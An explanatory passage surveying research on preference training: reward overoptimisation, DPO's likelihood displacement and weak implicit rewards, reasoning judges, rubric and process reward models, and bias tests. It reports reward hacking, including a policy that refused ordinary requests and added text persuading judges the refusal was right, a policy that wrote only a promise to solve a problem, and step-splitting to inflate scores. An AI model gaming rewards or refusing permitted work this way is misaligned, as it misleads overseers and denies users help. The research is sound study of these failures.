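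The choice of starting policy made a large difference, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. An overoptimised policy produces less varied responses, which gives later training little variation to learn from. This result does not refute the formula, which describes short rounds that stop before the policy overoptimises, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round. But it suggests that fresh labels are better at preventing overoptimisation than at reversing it.

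### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

Most of these curves measure how far one reward model departs from another. A gold reward model gives every response a single score, so its labels contain no preference cycles and no disagreement between groups of raters. The experiments also can't show when the gold model is wrong, because they define its score as the truth, and Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. People sometimes choose responses that only appear to meet their wishes, which is a second source of overoptimisation that the experiments leave out.

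In one example from the experiment, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 sampled answers, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as a better answer than the sponge, although most people would surely disagree.

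The gap between proxy and gold scores probably understates the gap between proxy scores and human judgement. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may make correlated errors, and comparing proxy and gold scores does not reveal a flaw that both models share. They also caution that their scaling laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the policies of 2022 were too weak to do.

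## Does training a language model directly on preferences avoid these failures?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training therefore never searches for text that a fixed scorer overrates. But the policy still learns a reward from the same kind of labels, and that reward is implicit in its probabilities.

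### How a policy becomes its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so calculating it is impractical. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

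−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

The implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less likely. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1 and β at 0.5, the trained policy gave the better response with probability 0.88. The implicit rewards for the two responses are 0.28 and −0.72, which differ by 1, just as the original scores do.

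Each training step pushes the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected one's down. The push is proportional to the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one, so pairs ranked in the wrong order count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### What DPO saves and what it keeps

RLHF trains several models and generates new text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and it can reuse public preference data. In the original tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, and it matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

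DPO still has every failure that comes from the labels. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, it has the same optimum as RLHF, so it amplifies raters' slight preference for flattery just as much. It also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, with the limits described earlier.

DPO has more trouble with pairs that always carry the same label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. An ordinary reward model can become overconfident in the same way, but RLHF then penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the margin instead. Its loss, which Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restate in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, is smallest when the two log ratios differ by 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target is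 reached when the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e⁵ (about 150) times the reference model's.

A falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy gives the chosen response more often than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the better response 1 per cent of the time and the worse one 99 per cent. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, which raises its probability to only 7 per cent. RLHF has the same optimum, so the poor result comes from staying close to a poor reference model, which both methods do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, instead argue from such cases that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough, and they add a constraint that favours the correct order.

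### When the policy cannot represent the right reward

The derivation assumes that the policy can give any response any probability. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest match to people's preferences among the rewards the policy can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models when preferences break the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas DPO's fit can go wrong even when preferences follow the formula exactly.

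In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so each response has a probability of 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Raising θ always makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | Method | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
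|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, the loss depends mostly on that pair. Response 1 should win 73 per cent of these comparisons, and DPO can move its predicted rate towards that figure only by raising θ. This makes the best response the least likely and pushes the average reward below its starting value. With balanced counts, DPO lowers θ instead. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact preference rates.

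RLHF with an accurate reward model could not make this policy worse than its starting point. Leaving θ at 0 gives an average reward of 1 and no KL penalty, so any policy that scores better on the objective must have a higher average reward. With β at 1, which reproduces the DPO figures, RLHF's optimal θ is about −1, where the average reward is 1.42.

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets let the model fit the labels without moving the policy in the wrong direction. A penalty limits them to reward changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least for small movements from the reference model. In the example, only the difference between the first two rewards affects which way θ should move, so responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. A θ of −0.5 gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding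 offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can then match every preference rate, however often each pair appears. The resulting policy is still well short of the RLHF optimum in this example because the theory relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained language models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with ten options each. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 25.4 to 27.1 per cent with DPO and to 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage tended to be larger when they trained only a small part of the network, as the theory suggests. But the offsets could also help by absorbing noisy labels, so the gain does not show how much harm the policy's limits had caused. AuxDPO also reserved about 81 gibibytes of memory on most of the eight processors,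 compared with 26 for DPO.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact words

An implicit reward can also rank responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with the usual scoring head, using the same starting models, data and loss for both.

In a controlled test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the agreeing ones as preferred. The scoring head and the implicit reward both ranked these replies perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the scoring head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had lowered the reward of replies that meant the same as the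 preferred ones.

Training a language model directly on preferences can lower the implicit reward of a reply that means much the same as a preferred one, because words compete for probability. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply, "Sure" can become less likely in the same position, which lowers its implicit reward. A scoring head instead reads the hidden state after the whole reply, and replies with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states. In a simplified setting with one-token replies and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward never does better than chance on tokens missing from its training data, while a scoring head can.

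They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
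| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The theory does not explain why it did better when models trained on chat judged maths and code.

Implicit reward models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against a popular explanation for the gap, which is that they must learn to write good answers, a harder task than recognising them. The researchers trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified 99.3 per cent of new cases correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the scoring head, yet the same model produced no correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward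 depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the odds to grow only about 22,000-fold, so a correct answer that starts at one in a trillion would still appear only about once in 45 million attempts.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical differences as causes of the gap. It remained when they trained scoring heads on the hidden states of every token, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

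Zhou and Li found a similar weakness in their test of varied preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four reward models with scoring heads ranked 61.9 to 70 per cent correctly. Those models had different training data, so this comparison is less controlled.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

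The DPO loss depends on the margin between two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the policy gives the chosen and rejected responses 20 per cent of the time each. If training lowers them to 10 and 1 per cent, the chosen response becomes 10 times as likely as the rejected one. But the combined probability of all other responses rises from 60 to 89 per cent, and the loss does not depend on what they are. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

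"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that training directly on preferences can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and made "Yes", the opposite answer, much more likely. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word.

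The vectors that a language model uses to represent words help explain the reversal. Training moves the model's hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. As a simplified example, place the words on a scale of negativity, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so the hidden state moves towards "Yes". This lowers the score of "Never" more than that of "No", so the margin grows, but it also raises the score of "Yes".

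Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests even when developers use it to train the model to refuse them. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, had each write two responses per prompt, and marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

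To find the pairs responsible, the researchers summed the hidden states across each response to get one vector for the preferred response (P) and one for the rejected response (R). Their similarity score is P·R − P·P, which is high when R points the same way as P and is at least as long. In tests on UltraFeedback, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' probability more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop.

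For the refusal data, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the probability of the preferred response, also kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 per cent, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again, so the filter had to discard most of the data.

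*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the practice of discarding difficult preference pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and uses a training schedule based on difficulty. In tests with Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, MixDPO beat two methods that add terms to the DPO loss, but these tests did not repeat the refusal experiment. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes other remedies, including extra fine-tuning before DPO and a loss called DPO-Positive that discourages any fall in the preferred response's probability.

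Another approach replaces DPO's KL divergence with a different measure. Many divergences, including KL, average a function f of t, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a method can resist displacement only if f is lowest at t = 1 or above. For KL divergence, f(t) is t log t, which is lowest at about t = 0.37, so standard DPO fails the condition. The proposed replacement, SquareDPO, reduced displacement in experiments, but meeting the condition does not guarantee that a method will avoid displacement.

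Viano and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels, which do not show whether both responses in a pair are good and the policy should imitate them, or both are bad and it should avoid them. Their method adds ratings of how much better the chosen response is, and it had the highest average win rate in tests on three models. But the gap in ratings can be zero whether two answers are both excellent or both terrible, so it still does not distinguish these cases.

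A fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. Developers often fine-tune the reference model π₀ on the preferred responses before starting DPO. If π₀ reproduces their distribution exactly, the average of log(π/π₀) over preferred responses equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy π differs from π₀. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality at first improved as these probabilities fell, then declined. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In mathematics most alternatives are wrong, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found DPO tends to weaken maths and reasoning.

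### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The same 2024 study tested whether direct methods produce the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found in RLHF. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

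Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak constraints, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, but a simple quadratic in the same distance measure fitted about as well. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the largest model's declined little or not at all with IPO.

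Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so longer summaries do not fully explain it. Developers also could not rely on the usual training statistics to decide when to stop training, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a probability of a third under the reference model. The data contain two comparisons of the first two responses, and each wins once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely. A policy that gives them 0.5 per cent each and the third response 99 per cent therefore fits as well as one that leaves all three unchanged. RLHF would penalise the first policy for a KL divergence of about 1.04 nats, and its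 reward model would score the third response. DPO does not penalise that divergence or score the third response, because β affects only the loss on the training pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes displacement to a failure to account fully for unseen responses, but researchers still disagree about how much this matters compared with similarity between the paired responses.

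Developers can cover more of these responses by sampling new pairs from the policy during training and having a reward model label them. This gives up some of DPO's simplicity and brings back the reward model's errors, since the policy learns from that model's labels. Drawing pairs from the model being trained also does not prevent displacement by itself. Displacement occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models had written their own training responses.

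## Do reward models that reason in writing fail differently?

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so nobody can tell whether it rewarded accuracy or length. Developers have tried three designs that spell out more of the judgement. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. A rubric-based judge marks a response against a written list of criteria, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution.

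### How a written judgement becomes a score

A generative reward model, or judge, usually reads two responses, criticises both and names the better one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a version in which response A's reward is the log probability that the model names A after writing its explanation. A judge can also score one response at a time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score each response from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 6 with probability 0.3, the reward is 7.4.

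Researchers hope that a reward model that has to list a response's faults will look for them instead of relying on surface features. Comparisons with scalar reward models on the same material modestly support this. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative models did not consistently beat scalar ones across three benchmarks. Large models that reasoned at length did better, but a 7-billion-parameter one did worse than even the weaker scalar models. *SHE* (2025) reports that, in a system for ranking e-commerce search results, a scalar reward model added 0.27 points to the baseline's score and a generative one added 0.62.

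Reasoning in writing takes a lot of compute. A scalar model processes each response once and generates no text, while the most thorough judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments wrote 982 tokens per judgement on average. They needed as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy. Comparing every pair of responses takes even more compute, and it made training about six times slower. *IRPM* (2026) describes schemes that need fewer comparisons, such as a knockout tournament or comparing every response with a single reference.

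### Order, authorship and repeated judgements

Unlike a scalar model, a judge that reads two responses together can favour one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of responses in both orders to 21 language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one of them 69 per cent of the time. Yet Qwen 3 8B's verdicts hardly changed when the researchers repeated the same question, with test–retest reliability above 0.95. High repeatability is not evidence of fairness, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

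Judges that reason in writing can give different verdicts on the same case because their words are sampled, a source of noise that scalar reward models don't have. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely word each time. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95 per cent of the time at that setting, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3 per cent of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

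*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares judges that write a short explanation with eight models that return only a probability for each answer. The probability-only models were more consistent and 37 times cheaper than explaining judges from 2026, but more biased. Swapping the order of the answers changed some of the verdicts of all eight, but hardly any of the 2026 judges' verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical probability-only model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. These models resemble scalar reward models, except that they read both answers at once. Most of them also differ from the explaining judges in other ways, so the lack of an explanation may not explain the difference in results.

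Position bias persists on harder material. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not in the other.

Judges also favour their own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly mark that criterion as met if they had written the response themselves. Hiding the author's name does little to help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing the names reduced the bias by about 8 per cent.

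In training, the danger is that some responses resemble the judge's writing more than others, so the policy can gain reward by imitating it.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Developers often train generative reward models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever their verdict matches the human label. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, whatever it writes, whereas a wrong argument in mathematics rarely leads to the right number. They compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that correct verdicts came with flawed critiques at rates of 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge.

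*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the human raters' specific reasons each of 19 models found. In one case, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that human experts preferred. o3's explanation mentioned that the other response broke the limit and left out the game's name, and it matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini's explanation matched none of them, and praised the winner's emojis and its claim to be under 100 characters. Overall, even the best models found about 40 per cent of the human reasons. The other points they made may still have been valid, since raters can leave out good reasons.

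*Tampered ML* reports a more favourable result. When the more capable models chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, their explanations for the correct choice identified the planted flaw more than 86 per cent of the time. Those pairs had one definite flaw to find, whereas ordinary preference pairs can differ in many ways.

Even when a judge's reasons are accurate, they may not have produced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added false labels to responses, such as a date (2025 or 1950) or an author (human or AI). Judges favoured the responses labelled as recent or human-written, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

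Both teams named Wang reward judges for giving the reasons that people gave. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons less like human ones, while multiplying the score for the verdict by a score for the reasons raised the match with human reasons from 25 to 37 per cent. This method requires human critiques, which are expensive, but using another language model to check the reasons works less well. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether they were sound 73 per cent of the time, while comparing their main points with a human critique gave the right answer 92 per cent of the time.

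### Training a policy against a reasoning judge

Liu and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and labelled the data used to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before giving a mark while others gave one directly. The researchers then trained policies against each Qwen3 judge and had the gold judge mark the results.

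| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mark, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct mark with gold judge's rubric, 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, trained on verdicts only, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, first trained on gold judge's reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.)

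The policies in the last row had learned to fool the gold judge as well, so their results are not the success for reasoning that they appear to be. In more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected, a policy built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused ordinary requests and added text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, without success.

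The smaller judge learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so it may have picked up the gold judge's errors as well as its skill. Gao and colleagues had warned about such shared errors.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A rubric replaces one overall impression with criteria that people can read and correct. A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the usual reward is

(sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights).

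Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advice to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of five less important criteria. An answer that meets those five but never mentions an ambulance gets 5 of the 10 points, the same as one that gives only the ambulance advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how policies exploit this by meeting easy criteria to offset a critical one they missed. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

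Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b to mark its answers against rubrics. Three frontier models then marked the same answers. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of the Qwen model's newly earned credit that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

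The wrongly credited answers met the criteria only superficially. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer covered only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35 per cent, the judge credited a point that the answer had implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in almost the same proportions.

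Accurate marking did not make the answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

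The rubrics put 90.2 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent on checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as a likely but unproven cause. Their judges without a rubric were also language models, whose preferences may differ from those of doctors or patients.

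The study also describes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier models' marks peaked, while the weak judge's marks kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by randomly leaving out criteria during training, so the policy cannot rely on a fixed list.

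### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Checking only the final answer cannot show where a solution went wrong, and it rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Process reward models are meant to solve both problems by scoring each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that a step's score can mean either the chance that the step is correct or the chance that the solution will eventually succeed. Developers must also choose how to combine the scores into one reward. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the reward is 0.7 using the last score, 0.2 using the lowest and 0.65 using the average.

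*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open process reward models. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length usually moved the reward by less than 0.1, so these models were largely free of the style biases of older scalar models. But they missed serious errors. The Qwen model's reward hardly changed when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, though the Skywork model's typically fell by about 0.8.

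The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, using only the process reward. With a small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With the Qwen reward model, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistakes because it contained no mathematics.

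To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy averaged 0.246, so 43 per cent of the gain came from wording. The other 57 per cent may not reflect better reasoning, because few answers were right. However, the problems were very hard for such a small policy, and a stronger one might more easily earn reward by solving them correctly.

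Averaging step scores creates a different loophole. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 0.75, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises the score to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed policies splitting simple operations to raise their scores, even though the step average made up only 40 per cent of the reward and an overall verdict made up the rest. Under another scheme, policies put the whole solution into one step.

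### Does reasoning remove the error or move it?

Reasoning seems to help judges that would otherwise overlook something. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models allowed to think first were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent on difficult chat questions when researchers added misleading cues. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer responses in any of their 21 judges.

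A judge that follows arguments can be misled by them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers 12 to 14 percentage points less often when the answers came with plausible explanations. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36 to 39 per cent of the time once a plausible one was added, compared with 10 per cent for an explanation with no supporting content. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification, so a policy can benefit without learning to manipulate judges.

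The claim that reasoning merely moves the error into the written criteria best fits Mahmoud and colleagues' results. With their stronger judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, and much of the remaining drop seems to come from gaps in the rubrics. That is still progress, because developers can read a rubric and add what is missing. But the claim does not explain Liu and colleagues' results, where the trick still worked even though the judge's instructions warned against it.

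### What evaluation metrics can teach

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics, the automatic measures researchers use to grade translations and summaries. Both score text in place of a person and can rely on spurious features. Yet less than 10 per cent of the two fields' citations were to each other's papers.

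Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark to show what reward-model researchers were missing. It chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59 per cent on those from Chinese, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o. In a second test, on whether a summary was faithful to its source, a metric trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model, but the metric had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, more than human raters did (73 per cent), which suggests that the two models relied on similar features.

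Gehrmann recommends that the fields share definitions of quality, methods of collecting labels and tests for spurious features, and that they check whether the size of a score is meaningful as well as its rank. Sharing this work would especially help rubric writers, since metric researchers have long studied how to define and grade separate aspects of quality. But Gehrmann opposes merging the fields, because a measure used as a training target no longer provides an independent check. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy illustrates the need for independence, since the same kind of answer wrongly received high scores from the training judge, the gold judge and the benchmark's judge, even though these were three different language models.

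## Which tests show what a reward model responds to?

Liu and colleagues read their refusing policy's answers and learned why AI judges rewarded it, but the policy had already gone wrong by then. Developers can run other tests directly on the reward model before they train anything against it.

### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is two responses that differ in only one property, so the difference between the scores a reward model gives them is the effect of that property. Comparing average scores across uncontrolled responses can mix several effects together. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the difference between their average scores includes the effect of typos as well as any preference for positive reviews.

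Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, and language models tend to change more than the instruction asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they had asked it to change. So they rewrite each response twice, first to change the property and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Neither rewrite contains the typos, so typos don't affect the comparison.

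They checked this on a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored everything with FsfairX, the reward model that favoured bold text and lists. Two of their reviews show how the scoring works. The effect is the score of the version that starts with a vowel minus the score of the other version.

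| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, original against first rewrite | Effect, first rewrite against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel, with typos: −7.6 | Consonant: −5.6 | Vowel: −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Consonant, no typos: −5.2 | Vowel: −5.2 | Consonant: −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward by an average of 1 point when the effect is estimated with one rewrite, but by only 0.05 points with two. In the full experiment, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

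The errors cancel only if the language model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally in both versions. This is plausible for typos but less so for length, because the language model may add facts when asked for a longer answer and remove them when asked for a shorter one.

On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length and complexity than double rewrites did. One reward model, designed to reduce biases found in FsfairX, had improved less on length than the averages suggested and may have started to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

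Uncorrected differences between paired responses can also affect training. In the control pairs used in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the politer response was 29 per cent longer and had 37 per cent more hedging words. It contained an exclamation mark in 41 per cent of pairs, while the other response never did. After the reward model was trained on these pairs, the correlation between its preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

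Researchers have to suspect a property before they can test for it. Ready-made test sets help with commonly suspected properties. JudgeBiasBench, one of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026), has rewritten responses for seven of them, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority. A measured effect may not be a fault, so Fein and colleagues built their length and hedging tests from questions with known answers.

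### Changing the wording but not the meaning

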